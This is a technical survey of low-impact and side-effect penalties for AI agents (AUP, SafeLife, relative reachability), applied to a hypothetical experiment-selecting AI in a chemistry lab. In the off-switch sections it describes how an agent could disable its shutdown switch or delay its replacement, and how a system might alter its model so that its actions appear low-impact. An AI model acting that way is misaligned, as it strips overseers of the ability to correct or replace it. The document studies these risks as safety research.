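These gridworlds have dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead uses SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many live neighbours they have, and simple patterns can grow into chaotic ones. A SafeLife agent moves through the grid and earns reward by creating or removing certain cells, but it can disturb a pattern just by approaching it. The reward ignores fragile green patterns. The paper measures side effects by comparing where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

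SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn a goal that assigns each state its own random reward. The researchers had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. This one compressed each view of the grid to a single number, which served as the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue that goal. The researchers then froze the network that estimated the goal's attainable value and trained the agent on the real task for 3.9 million steps, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

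| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The auxiliary goal contained no instruction to protect green cells, yet AUP reduced the damage to them in all four tasks. This is the best evidence in the two studies that a penalty can reduce harms nobody listed. But between a quarter and three quarters of the side effects remained, and the researchers evaluated the agents on the same levels used for training. In a separate test on the easy task, they also generated a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the variety of levels, but even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than using no penalty.

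A simpler penalty, which charged the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random events. It also earned less reward, and in the task with random events it usually earned none. AUP penalizes a change less if the agent can easily reverse it, and the study proves a bound on this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then no goal's attainable value differs between them by more than

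(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 per day, the value of a goal can be at most 100. A change that takes two days to undo can shift that value by about 2, and one that takes 60 days can shift it by about 45.

To the researchers' surprise, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, whereas more goals had helped in the gridworlds. Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. A random auxiliary goal without the autoencoder did well in the task with random events but barely reduced side effects in the others. The researchers had not tested AUP in worlds that the agent can only partly observe, which is the normal situation in a laboratory. They also note that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it trains, so a laboratory would have to train it in simulation.

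### Uncertain goals and uncertain states

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, later observed that researchers had not agreed on what formal problem side-effect penalties solve, and proposed one. In this problem, an assistant acts on a provisional goal until a person reveals the true one. Its best policy weighs the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be the true one. Under this interpretation, a laboratory's auxiliary goals are guesses about what it will want next. Being better able to pursue them is an advantage, so this formulation gives no reason for AUP's penalty on gains.

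*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati, replaces attainable values with scores from several evaluators. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to an agent that cannot observe the full state of the world. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Let b be the agent's beliefs about the state before an action, b′ its beliefs afterwards, and u_i(S) a number from 0 to 1 that rates state S on auxiliary measure i. With k measures, the penalty is

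(1/k) · Σ |E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)]|,

where E_b is the average over the states the agent considers possible under b. One measure, for instance, could be whether the off switch works.

This formula uses a symbolic no-op that leaves the world as it is, so the baseline is the agent's current belief. That would be a problem in a laboratory, where solvent evaporates and people keep working whether or not the agent acts. In the earlier example with two bays, the full 22 ppm rise in solvent vapor would count as impact, including the 15 ppm of background drift.

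Low impact ranks fourth among the agent's five objectives, below deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch and telling the truth, and above the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh even the smallest possible impact penalty, so the penalty works more like a constraint. On the crystallization bench, the agent would score higher by idling than by running any experiment with a measurable impact, however valuable.

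Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy is to propose an action and wait for a person's approval. Over many rounds, the theorem limits the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned the five objectives and how well it plans, and it loosens quickly with each added round. With a discount factor of 0.4, one of the terms that multiplies the error is already about 6,400 after ten rounds. For discount factors of one half or more, larger weights alone cannot satisfy the theorem's conditions, and Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Slow contamination affects the agent's choices meaningfully only if the discount factor is close to 1, so the guarantee is hardest to obtain for some of the effects a laboratory most wants to prevent.

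### Three auxiliary goals on one bench

This invented case uses new figures for experiments A and B. There are three auxiliary goals, each to make as many good batches as possible of a different material over the next month. Each goal's value is the number of good batches the laboratory would expect to make if it worked only on that goal. Experiment A reveals a better cooling rate for the first material and leaves the bench clean. Experiment B leaves seed crystals that spoil batches of the second material, but its results slightly improve the recipe for the third.

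| | Idle bench | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First material | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Second material | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Third material | 6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Scaled penalty, any change | 0 | 1/24 = 0.042 | 3.6/24 = 0.15 |
| Scaled penalty, losses only | 0 | 0 | 3/24 = 0.125 |

With scores of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, A ranks above B once λ exceeds about 2.8 if the penalty counts any change, or 2.4 if it counts only losses. Both versions rank the experiments sensibly, but in the first, A's entire penalty comes from what the laboratory learned from it.

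This gets worse as experiments become more informative. Suppose experiment E leaves the bench clean and shows how to make 30% more of all three materials. The values rise to 13, 10.4 and 7.8, so the scaled penalty is 7.2/24 = 0.3, twice as large as B's. If E scores 0.9 and λ is 3, its final score is 0, while B's is still 0.45. The selector therefore ranks B, which contaminates the bench, above an experiment that improves all three recipes.

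The gridworld studies could not have revealed this problem. In theory, attainable value is what the best possible policy would achieve, and a system that already has that policy has nothing left to learn. A laboratory's attainable value depends on what its staff and its model know, which an experiment is supposed to change.

A belief-based penalty can have the same fault. Suppose a chemist thinks a bottle has a 0.8 probability of being pure and runs a test that gives the answer without affecting the bottle. Her belief moves to 1 or to 0, a change of 0.2 or 0.8. If the selector calculates the change for each result and then averages the changes, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If it averages the two possible beliefs before calculating the change, the average is still 0.8 and the penalty is zero.

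### Holding knowledge fixed or counting only losses

One remedy is to calculate attainable values before and after the experiment using the same knowledge. The selector would simulate the physical state B leaves behind, but keep B's measurements out of the surrogate model it uses to judge what the bench could achieve. Researchers did something similar in SafeLife when they froze the value network, although for them it was a step in the training procedure. With knowledge fixed, A's penalty falls to 0 and B's to 0.125, because the improved recipe no longer counts.

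The other remedy, counting only losses, gives the same two numbers and does not require the selector to separate knowledge from physical change. The two remedies differ in other cases. The table assumes that each change affects one goal by 3 of the 24 batches.

| What the experiment does | Knowledge fixed, any change counts | Knowledge updated, only losses count | Knowledge fixed, only losses count |
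|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminates the bench but reveals a recipe that makes up for it | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Leaves behind a useful stock of precursor | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals that a material is easier or harder to make than expected | 0 | 0.063 | 0 |

In the first case, the physical damage should still count toward the penalty, even though the laboratory can make as much of the second material as before. The auxiliary goals are meant to represent goals nobody has listed, and seed crystals may spoil other materials that the new recipe doesn't help make.

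In the last row, which concerns bad news, the laboratory expects 8 batches because it thinks 11 and 5 are equally likely, and the experiment shows which is right. On average, new information cannot reduce what the laboratory could achieve, because the laboratory could ignore it. But if the selector calculates losses separately for each result, the bad result counts as a loss of 3 batches even though nothing happened to the bench. Because that result has a probability of one half, the expected penalty is 0.063. Calculating losses separately is the cautious method for physical risks, such as the experiment that might save or kill a cell culture. Holding knowledge fixed lets a laboratory use that method without penalizing bad news.

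The combination in the last column therefore suits experiment selection best, though it has limits. Some products of an experiment are both physical and informative, such as a reference crystal that makes later measurements more accurate. A model frozen before B may also omit the harm that seed crystals do, and the penalty would then not count the loss. Neither remedy penalizes dangerous knowledge, such as a result that shows how to make a pathogen spread more easily, so laboratories need explicit constraints and human review for that.

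### Gains and the off switch

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. In the Correction environment, the agent earns no task reward after shutdown, so it has a motive to disable the switch. Shutdown also makes every auxiliary goal unattainable, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, which a penalty on losses alone would not discourage.

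A selector that scores one experiment at a time has no incentive to keep itself running, because its ranking gives no credit for that. The concern returns if the system plans whole campaigns and counts their later benefits, or if robots carry out its recommendations without review, which effectively turns the recommendations into actions. For example, suppose the staff plan to replace the selector on Friday, and it recommends a three-week experiment that only it can control. The staff would have to abandon the experiment or postpone the replacement.

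Postponing the replacement is a gain for the selector but a loss for the staff, who can no longer replace it when they want to. If the auxiliary goals describe what the staff can do, and include stopping or replacing the selector at any time, a losses-only penalty will count the postponement. Nayebi makes access to the off switch a separate objective that ranks above both low impact and the task. For a laboratory, an explicit constraint that staff must be able to stop every run would have much the same effect. The penalty could then ignore gains, and the off switch would still be protected.

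### Whose abilities count

The original AUP measures what the agent itself could do. For an experiment selector, it is again natural to measure what the whole laboratory, including its staff, could do, but this can still leave out effects on the neighbours.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticize AUP and relative reachability for considering only the agent's own future abilities. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around all day, long after it has stopped needing it. The agent can still do everything it could before, but nobody else can use the tool. Their alternative adds the value that others could attain from the final state to the agent's reward. The agent may not know who these others are or what they want, so it averages over a set of possible value functions V with probabilities P(V). A version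 that gives no credit for improvements adds

Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s_0)),

where s′ is the final state and s_0 the initial one. A laboratory should replace s_0 with the state that would follow from an idle bench, because a starting-state baseline encourages interference.

Suppose experiment D occupies a shared x-ray instrument for a week. The group that runs D doesn't need the instrument for its own goals, so their values stay at 10, 8 and 6, and a penalty based on them is zero. A neighbouring group has two goals worth 9 and 7, and the second falls to 3. If the selector pools the two groups, the scaled loss is 4/40 = 0.1. If it scales the neighbours' loss by their own total, the result is 4/16 = 0.25. Pooling makes a group's loss look smaller as more groups are included, so calculating each group's scaled loss separately and using the largest is safer. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose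 a similar rule that rewards the agent according to the expected return of whoever is worst off.

This works for groups that share a building and can describe their plans. It is much harder to do for people outside, such as residents downwind or workers at the plant that treats the laboratory's wastewater. The SafeLife study warns that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values. For example, solvent can be poured down a drain without affecting the goals of any group in the building.

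*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) defines harm by what happens to the person affected. In its small simulated world, an agent may give people water, and harm is recorded if it poisons someone or fails to serve a request in time. This captures harm that measuring the agent's own abilities would miss, but someone has to list the harms beforehand. For the wastewater, a limit on what may go down the drain is simpler and more reliable than an estimate of what thousands of strangers might want to do.

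## Which variables describe the state of a laboratory

An impact penalty needs a list of variables, though not a list of harms. Relative reachability and AUP both compare forecasts of what the bench could do, and a forecast can use only what the state representation contains. Suppose the state of the crystallization bench consists of temperature, pressure and stock levels. Experiment B leaves temperature and pressure unchanged and uses no more stock than experiment A. The bench still has its reagents and its equipment still works, so the selector's model predicts that the bench can make all 20 materials. B's deviation is therefore 0, its score stays at 0.9, and no penalty weight λ can make A score higher than B.

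Naming the 20 materials as things worth keeping does not solve this, because the selector still has to predict the loss. If a clean bench and a contaminated one have the same temperature, pressure and stocks, the model describes them identically and makes the same forecast for both.

A count of stray seed crystals would distinguish the two benches. But a designer who thought of adding that count would already have thought of the hazard and could have written a constraint for it. The penalty is useful as a backstop only if a laboratory can choose variables that also register harms nobody anticipated.

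### Billions of coarse variables

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed describing the world with a very large and varied set of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. None of these needs to matter for safety. Armstrong and Levinstein were worried that a very powerful AI system might reshape the world in pursuit of a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and hoped that with millions or billions of variables, it could not gain great power without disturbing some.

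Each combination of values forms a cell, and two worlds in the same cell count as the same world. If X is the event that someone switches the AI system on, and V is a cell, the penalty is

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

the largest change in the probability of any cell. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI system estimates the probabilities itself. The definitions can also be rough. The stock exchange figure could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire, as long as the same definition applies with and without the AI system.

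Seed crystals on a bench do not affect Io, so a laboratory would need variables that can be measured nearby. These do not have to measure the harm directly, because a variable can serve as a proxy for things people care about. Naiff and Goel give the example of the moon disappearing, which we would call a high impact even if we cared only about the knock-on effects. A laboratory could count dust particles in the air, weigh its waste bottles, photograph its work surfaces and leave out open dishes of solutions that crystallize easily. A dish that turns solid overnight would suggest stray seeds, and a chemist could set out dishes for all 20 materials without suspecting any particular experiment.

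The formula needs changing because it uses the largest change in any one cell's probability, which can shrink as the laboratory adds variables. Ten independent readings, each equally likely to be high or low on an idle bench, form 1,024 cells, each with a probability of about 0.001. An experiment that permanently fixes one reading at "high" doubles the probability of half the cells and reduces the others to zero, so no cell changes by more than about 0.001. The total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, suits a laboratory better. It adds up the sizes of the changes over all the cells and halves the total, which gives 0.5 in this example. The maximum suits Armstrong and Levinstein's case, in which a powerful system might make one cell almost certain.

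Naiff and Goel write the variables as a list of numbers and suggest, as one option, measuring the expected largest difference in any of them. This avoids tiny cells, but only the largest difference counts. Suppose A and B both lower a solvent level by 0.3 on some common scale, and B also raises the particle count by 0.2. The largest difference is 0.3 for both experiments, so the contamination adds nothing. Adding the differences gives 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. Averaging them over 1,000 variables gives 0.0003 and 0.0005, which keeps the order but requires a much larger λ, and someone would have to readjust λ each time the laboratory installed a sensor.

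The description of the laboratory must also omit some variables. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI system's own electricity consumption, which shows directly whether it is on, but they would allow the consumption of the whole county, where the system's share may be indistinguishable from noise. On a bench, the robot's run counter and the entry in the experiment log should be excluded for the same reason. The intended product also needs an exemption. Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the AI system's output message by comparing worlds in which the same message appears, and they warn that this does not make the message itself safe. The same kind of exemption would cover a newly made crystal that turned out to be explosive, so the product needs explicit constraints.

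### Chaos and fine detail

If the state is described in enough detail, every action looks large. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that anything an AI system does rearranges particles, and that the differences compound over time. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and she beats Bob. They argue that the breakfast should not count as high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close.

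Consider a robot that runs crystallization experiments overnight. If the state records the position of every crystal and when it began to form, almost any movement of the robot arm leads to a different state than if the robot had stayed idle. Recording only how many solutions have crystallized by morning removes much of this difference, but it also discards information such as which solutions crystallized. A laboratory that needs to know that would have to add it to the state.

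Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse variables are enough, because small disturbances can still show up in them, as they do in the weather. An advanced system may also need to change its own variables to make better predictions, and its designers would then lose control over how fine they are. They narrow the problem by separating typical actions, which are useful for many tasks, from atypical ones. A penalty can react strongly to atypical actions with little harm, but it stops normal work if it reacts that way to typical ones. For a laboratory, this suggests checking that moving a plate or dispensing water has a deviation near zero. If it does not, the variables are too fine.

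### Comparing probabilities instead of single histories

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula compares probabilities, which keeps much of the chaos out of the measured deviation. Suppose each of ten vials on the bench has a 50% chance of crystallizing during an idle night. A harmless run changes which vials crystallize but leaves the chance at 50%. A run that spreads seed crystals raises it to 80%. The table compares two ways of measuring the deviation.

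| Run | Vials that differ between one simulated run and one simulated idle night, on average | Extra vials expected to crystallize |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 5 | 0 |
| Spreads seed crystals | 5 | 3 |

The first measure does not distinguish the two runs. A vial with an even chance of crystallizing on the idle night will differ from the same vial in the other simulation half the time, whatever happens there. Giving both simulations the same random numbers does not help if the robot's movement alone can change the outcome. The second measure compares the probabilities of crystallization, and it shows a deviation only for the run that spreads seed crystals.

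Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty of this kind in 2021, but some later proposals come close. The penalty that Griffin and colleagues tested in gridworlds in 2022 accounts for chance, but according to Naiff and Goel's summary, it measures a distance for each outcome instead of comparing the two distributions. Nayebi's belief-based penalty compares averages, which can stay the same while extreme outcomes become more likely.

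A laboratory with a simulator could estimate the probabilities by running it many times with and without the experiment, but the estimates would contain sampling noise. With 1,000 simulations of each case and an event whose true chance is 50% in both, the two estimates will differ by about 0.018 on average. The penalty counts differences in either direction, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. Over 1,000 independent variables like this, a harmless run would have a total deviation of about 18. That total would typically vary by about 0.4 between sets of simulations by chance alone, which would hide a real change of 0.3 in one variable. Billions of variables are therefore practical only for a system that can estimate the probabilities far more precisely, and a laboratory would do better with a few dozen that it can forecast well.

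The choice of distance between distributions also matters. Armstrong and Levinstein rule out Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard choice, because it becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to something that can happen under the other. An experiment always leaves a log entry that an idle bench never has, so if the state included that entry, every experiment would have an infinite deviation. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, but it would equal 1 for every experiment, which is no more useful. With either measure, the laboratory has to exclude the log entry from the state.

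Comparing probabilities also makes an action look harmless when the model does not know what it will do, because the forecasts with and without the action are nearly the same and the deviation is small. Armstrong and Levinstein see this as an advantage, since it helps separate small inadvertent effects from the large deliberate ones they want to prevent. But in a laboratory the harms are mostly inadvertent, and a model that has no information about seed crystals will give B the same forecast as an idle night. Lindner and colleagues note that better models have the opposite problem, because a system that can predict the detailed consequences of its actions will find more differences to penalize. They advise against limiting its predictions to avoid this, since it needs them to prevent side effects.

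### Detectability as a test of the variables

Another measure from Armstrong and Levinstein does not require a chosen list of variables. An ideal observer receives a random sample of the evidence left in the world, one bit at a time, and tries to tell whether the AI system was ever on. The measure is the share of the evidence the observer must receive before the sample fits one answer, on average, more than ten times as well as the other. A small share means the system had a conspicuous effect, so a penalty based on this measure would have to rise as the share falls.

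A laboratory could approximate the observer by training a classifier to detect whether an experiment ran overnight, using camera images and sensor readings from the next morning. The log and the product would be hidden from it. If 1,000 independent readings favour the right answer by an average factor of 1.1 each, 25 of them (2.5%) are enough for a combined factor above ten. With an average factor of 1.5, six are enough.

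This would make a poor penalty by itself because it would penalize harmless changes that are easy to detect, such as a warm hotplate. It works better as an audit of the state representation. If the classifier can tell mornings after B from idle mornings, but the selector's variables have the same values on both, those variables omit something that B changes. A person can look at the images to find out what. The audit needs several runs of B, so it helps with side effects that recur, but not with their first occurrence.

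### Quantity and toxicity

An impact penalty must reduce even a complete set of variables to a number, and the size of a change is a poor measure of its harm. In the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, a penalty on the mass of waste can favour a small toxic stream over a large harmless one. The obvious remedy is to multiply the mass of each waste by a toxicity weight. The table does this for three invented routes to the same product, with a weight of 1 for harmless gas and 50 for a known toxic compound.

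| Route | Waste | Mass alone | Weighted, untested compounds at 1 | Weighted, untested compounds at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 kg of harmless gas | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 6 kg of a known toxic compound | 6 | 300 | 300 |
| Third | 6 kg of an untested compound | 6 | 6 | 300 |

The weight for the toxic compound can be rough, since any value above 10/6, or about 1.7, ranks the first route ahead of the second. The third route is harder to rank because its byproduct is untested and has to be given a default weight. A low default makes the penalty favour untested byproducts, while a high one discourages the new chemistry that the laboratory is meant to do. A system that proposes new materials will often encounter untested compounds, so the default will decide many of its rankings.

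Lindner and colleagues expect this kind of problem. AUP and related measures let a designer express which changes are bad by choosing the goals the measures use, but those goals must reflect human values across every state the system might reach. Choosing them is open to the same errors as writing the original reward.

Naiff and Goel are more hopeful about learning what counts as a large impact. People who disagree about whether an event is good may still agree that it is large, and where they disagree about size, a designer can use the highest estimate. Overestimating an impact then makes the system less useful but not dangerous. This reasoning holds when the alternative is running no experiment. It is weaker when the selector is choosing between routes, because giving one compound too much weight can lead it to choose another whose toxicity has been underestimated.

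Life-cycle assessment counts even more, adding up a product's effects from raw materials to disposal and converting each emission into a common unit such as the equivalent mass of carbon dioxide. An experiment might avoid 20 millilitres of a hazardous solvent but require a reagent whose manufacture leaves 2 kilograms of waste at a factory. A life-cycle measure would include that waste. To get a single penalty, though, someone has to decide how to weigh toxicity against warming and how far back along the supply chain to go.

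None of these weights would help with experiment B. Its seed crystals might weigh less than a milligram and be harmless to people, so their toxicity score is close to zero, yet they remove a quarter of the bench's materials. Solvent vapor can harm a neighbour without reducing what the bench can make. Measures of lost options and measures of toxicity therefore need different variables.

### What laboratory software records

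Laboratories already keep detailed records for other purposes, and these are the most likely source of state variables. In *PUDA*, Ren, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe software that sits between AI agents and laboratory instruments. Its database has separate tables for projects, protocols, runs, samples, measurements and commands, and the system also keeps the latest state of each machine. Before a command reaches the hardware, PUDA checks that the command exists, that it has the required inputs, and that their values have the right type and are within the allowed range. Ren and colleagues say that PUDA does not certify chemical safety, and they leave a simulator to future work. After experiment B, PUDA's records would contain a series of completed commands and a good measurement.

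VERID, the Google system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, has a much richer description of the bench. Its digital twin stores the position, shape and status of every item on the robot's deck, and the identity, volume and liquid height of the contents. The simulated run that checks each protocol also tracks mass balance, pipette tips, geometry and elapsed time. In one test it rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once, because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The simulation is deterministic and produces one outcome for each plan, so it could not supply the probabilities needed for the comparison with the ten vials.

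The same tests, which used only food dye and water, show how a missing variable can be discovered. One of the eight pipetting channels appeared to deliver far too little dye, but it was correct and the other seven had delivered too much. Mixing had coated the inside of their tips with a film of concentrated dye, which added about 4.9 microlitres to an intended 12. The AI agent running the experiment noticed that the eighth channel had stayed dry during an earlier mixing step, so it repeated the step with a different channel left out, and the apparent shortfall moved to that channel. VERID's accounts did not include the film, and the agent found it because the film changed a quantity the laboratory was already measuring. Seed crystals would be discovered in the same way only when somebody next tried to make one of the five affected materials.

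*Safe-SDL* has the broadest definition of state, which also includes the progress of each procedure. But it is a framework, so each laboratory has to choose the actual variables. It recommends digital twins that predict a range of outcomes with probabilities and compare each prediction with later sensor readings. If the two keep diverging, the laboratory restricts operations until someone finds the cause. This could catch some unmodeled side effects without naming them, since a contaminated bench will eventually produce results that the twin did not predict.

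Sensor readings can also be misleading. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected ring-shaped byproduct along with the intended compound. Standard mass spectrometry could not distinguish the two because they had the same mass-to-charge ratio. The system concluded that the step had worked, continued, and ended up with a complex mixture. In response, the laboratory added nuclear magnetic resonance, which responds to a molecule's structure. *Safe-SDL* also traces reported incidents in self-driving laboratories, including runaway heating, robot collisions and mistaken reagents, to gaps in the specified limits, missing sensors for relevant variables and poor checking of AI-generated procedures. Gaps in the limits and missing sensors would weaken an impact penalty as well as the constraints.

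Another way to extend the state is to use the logs. PUDA's command records already show whether experiment B has run since the last deep clean, and a model could use that fact without any measurement of seeds. Naiff and Goel recommend studying impact with models of this kind, which predict the next observation from the whole sequence of earlier ones instead of assuming that the system can observe the full state. If five materials failed after B last month, such a model could learn to predict the same failures after B runs again, but it would have had no basis for predicting them the first time.

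### Waste, drains, air and neighbouring benches

VERID's published description covers the deck and the instruments around it, but an experiment's effects reach further. Liquid goes into waste bottles and drains, vapor and dust go into the air, and people carry tools and samples to other benches. The table lists some variables that could extend the state beyond the deck.

| Place | What records of volumes and machines can miss | Variables to add |
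|---|---|---|
| Waste bottles | Which substances have met in the bottle | Contents of every transfer, bottle temperature and pressure |
| Drains | What went down the sink, including by hand | Flow and acidity |
| Room air | Vapor, dust and seed crystals | Vapor level, particle count, open test dishes |
| Neighbouring benches | Shared tools and other groups' samples | Scans of shared items, results of routine control samples |

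Waste bottles deserve particular attention because the danger can begin after the experiment has ended. Suppose a run on the crystallization bench finishes with a rinse of concentrated nitric acid, and a pump sends the rinse to a waste bottle that already contains ethanol. Nitric acid oxidizes ethanol, giving off heat and gas, and the reaction may start slowly. The instrument reports a good result, the robots park, and two hours later the closed bottle bursts. The run never exceeded its temperature and pressure limits, which applied only to the reaction vessel.

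Whether a penalty could prevent this depends on how the state describes the bottle. If the state contains only the volume, the rinse takes the bottle from, say, 30% to 35% full, and the deviation is tiny. A list of contents is much more useful. VERID already checks proposed steps against rules on chemical compatibility, and a rule against mixing nitric acid with alcohols would block the transfer if the waste bottle were part of the twin. That rule would be an explicit constraint, which works only for combinations somebody has listed.

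A variable that counts pairs of substances meeting for the first time would need no such list. If the bottle already holds six substances that have often shared a bottle, and nitric acid has never been mixed with any of them, the transfer creates six new pairs. Sending the rinse to an empty bottle creates none. If the deviation included this count, the selector would favour the protocol that uses a separate bottle, even though its model does not identify which of the six pairs is dangerous. The count would also penalize harmless combinations, so the laboratory would use some extra bottles. A pair that has met safely when dilute could still react when concentrated, so the record should include concentrations.

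This case also shows why comparing variables one at a time can fail. Suppose that acid goes into the bottle on half of all days and alcohol on the other half, and that someone empties the bottle each night. A new schedule then makes the two independent. Each still goes in on half of all days, but the chance of a dangerous mixture on a given day rises from 0 to 25%. To capture this change, the state needs a variable for whether the bottle contains both.

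For other leaks, a laboratory could use conservation of mass. If 100 millilitres of solvent enter a run and the product, vessels and waste bottle together account for 97, the other 3 have gone somewhere else. Recording the unaccounted amount covers spills, evaporation and forgotten vials without a list of places where solvent might go. This method cannot detect seed crystals, because the smallest harmful amount is far below its measurement error, and it misses whatever people pour by hand unless they scan the bottle first.

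No boundary will be wide enough to include every effect, and each extension adds more background drift to correct for. The boundary should probably end where someone else's monitoring begins. The state could include the waste bottle until a contractor collects it, and the drain as far as the building's sampling point. Effects beyond those points would need limits agreed with the people responsible for them.

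### When the variables change

The variables that describe a laboratory will change as people learn what they should have been recording. Before 1998, an inventory of ritonavir needed only one entry for the amount of crystalline drug. After the second crystal form appeared, that entry covered two solids with different solubility, and a penalty based on it would have registered no change when one replaced the other. Naiff and Goel call for research on how impact measures behave when a model's concepts split in this way. They compare the change to that of someone who loses their faith and no longer thinks private blasphemy has any impact.

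Changes to the software can have the same effect without anyone noticing. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty relies on the AI system's own probability estimates, and they warn that if the definition is sloppy, a change in how the system preprocesses its inputs could change the penalty. Naiff and Goel add that a goal-pursuing system would have an incentive to alter its model so that its actions appear to have little impact. A selector trained only for accurate prediction has no such incentive, but a research group that wants its experiment approved might, since removing a variable the experiment would affect lowers the penalty.

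A laboratory could keep a fixed set of past experiments, some harmless and some known to have caused contamination, and recalculate their deviations whenever it retrains the model, replaces a sensor or edits the list of variables, much as software developers rerun old tests after each change. If the score for a known contamination drops to near zero, the new representation has lost information that the old one contained.

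## Turning the penalty into a rule for choosing experiments

Once a laboratory has a deviation for each candidate experiment, it needs a rule for using it. It can subtract the deviation from the experiment's score, refuse every experiment whose deviation is above a cap, or send experiments with high deviations to a person for review. In the running example, experiment A has a deviation of 0 and experiment B has a deviation of 0.075, which is the expected share of the bench's 20 materials that B would put out of reach.

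### Subtracting, capping and asking for review

When the penalty is subtracted from the score, A keeps its 0.6 and B drops to 0.9 − 0.075λ, where λ is the penalty weight. B scores below A once λ exceeds 0.3/0.075 = 4, and below doing nothing once λ exceeds 0.9/0.075 = 12. Between those two values, the selector picks B only if A is unavailable. At λ = 5, for example, it picks A, but if A's reagents have run out, it picks B, whose score of 0.525 is still better than doing nothing.

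To prevent a high score from offsetting an arbitrarily large deviation, Armstrong and Levinstein want the score to have an upper bound and results close to that bound to be fairly easy to obtain. The bench's scores are at most 1, so no experiment with a deviation above 1/λ can beat idling. Expected improvement, the usual score in Bayesian optimization, has no fixed upper bound, so a laboratory using it would have to rescale it first.

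A cap works like an explicit constraint on impact. With a cap of 0.05, the selector discards B whatever its score and picks the best remaining experiment. The deviation measure can be less accurate with a cap than with subtraction. Naiff and Goel argue that if a system must stay below some tolerance, the measure has to be accurate mainly below that tolerance. If B's measured deviation were 0.075 but its true deviation were 0.3, subtraction would apply only a quarter of the right penalty, but the cap would still exclude B. A cap also doesn't require deciding how much scientific benefit would justify a given loss of materials.

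Its weakness is that it checks only whether each experiment's deviation is under the cap, so an experiment with a score of 1 and a deviation of 0.051 fails, while one with a score of 0.2 and a deviation of 0.049 passes. Any number of small losses can also pass one at a time. Keeping a running total helps with these. For example, a monthly budget of 0.05 would allow 20 runs of a routine experiment with a deviation of 0.0025.

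Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high deviation could prompt the system to ask its designer for feedback, particularly when a high task reward conflicts with the penalty. B fits that description. A chemist reviewing it might refuse it, approve it, or move it into a sealed enclosure and have the selector score it again. To choose well, she needs to know which five materials are at risk and how likely the loss is, and she can't work out either from "0.075" alone.

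| Rule | A and B both available | Only B available |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract, with λ = 5 | Runs A | Runs B |
| Cap at 0.05 | Runs A | Leaves the bench idle |
| Review above 0.05 | Asks a chemist about B | Asks a chemist about B |

If the threshold flagged 2% of a campaign with 36,000 reactions, the size of Ginkgo's, staff would have to review 720 proposals. A laboratory can reduce that number by combining the rules. It would subtract the deviation from every score, ask a person only when the top-scoring proposal still has a deviation above 0.05, and refuse any proposal with a deviation above a much higher cap.

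### Rare large losses

All three rules share a problem because the deviation is an average over possible outcomes. An experiment with a 1% chance of ruining all 20 materials has an expected deviation of 0.01, while one that is certain to use up a single material has a deviation of 0.05. With λ at 5, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.25, so the penalty for the certain small loss is five times the penalty for a small chance of leaving the bench unable to do anything.

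That ratio is right if every lost material does the same harm, but not if a laboratory could work around one missing material and would have to close after losing all of them. Naiff and Goel compare the trade-off between value and impact to the one investors make between return and risk, and suggest borrowing objectives from economics. One candidate is expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes.

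| Experiment | Expected deviation | Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 1 material | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B: 30% chance of losing 5 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% chance of losing all 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

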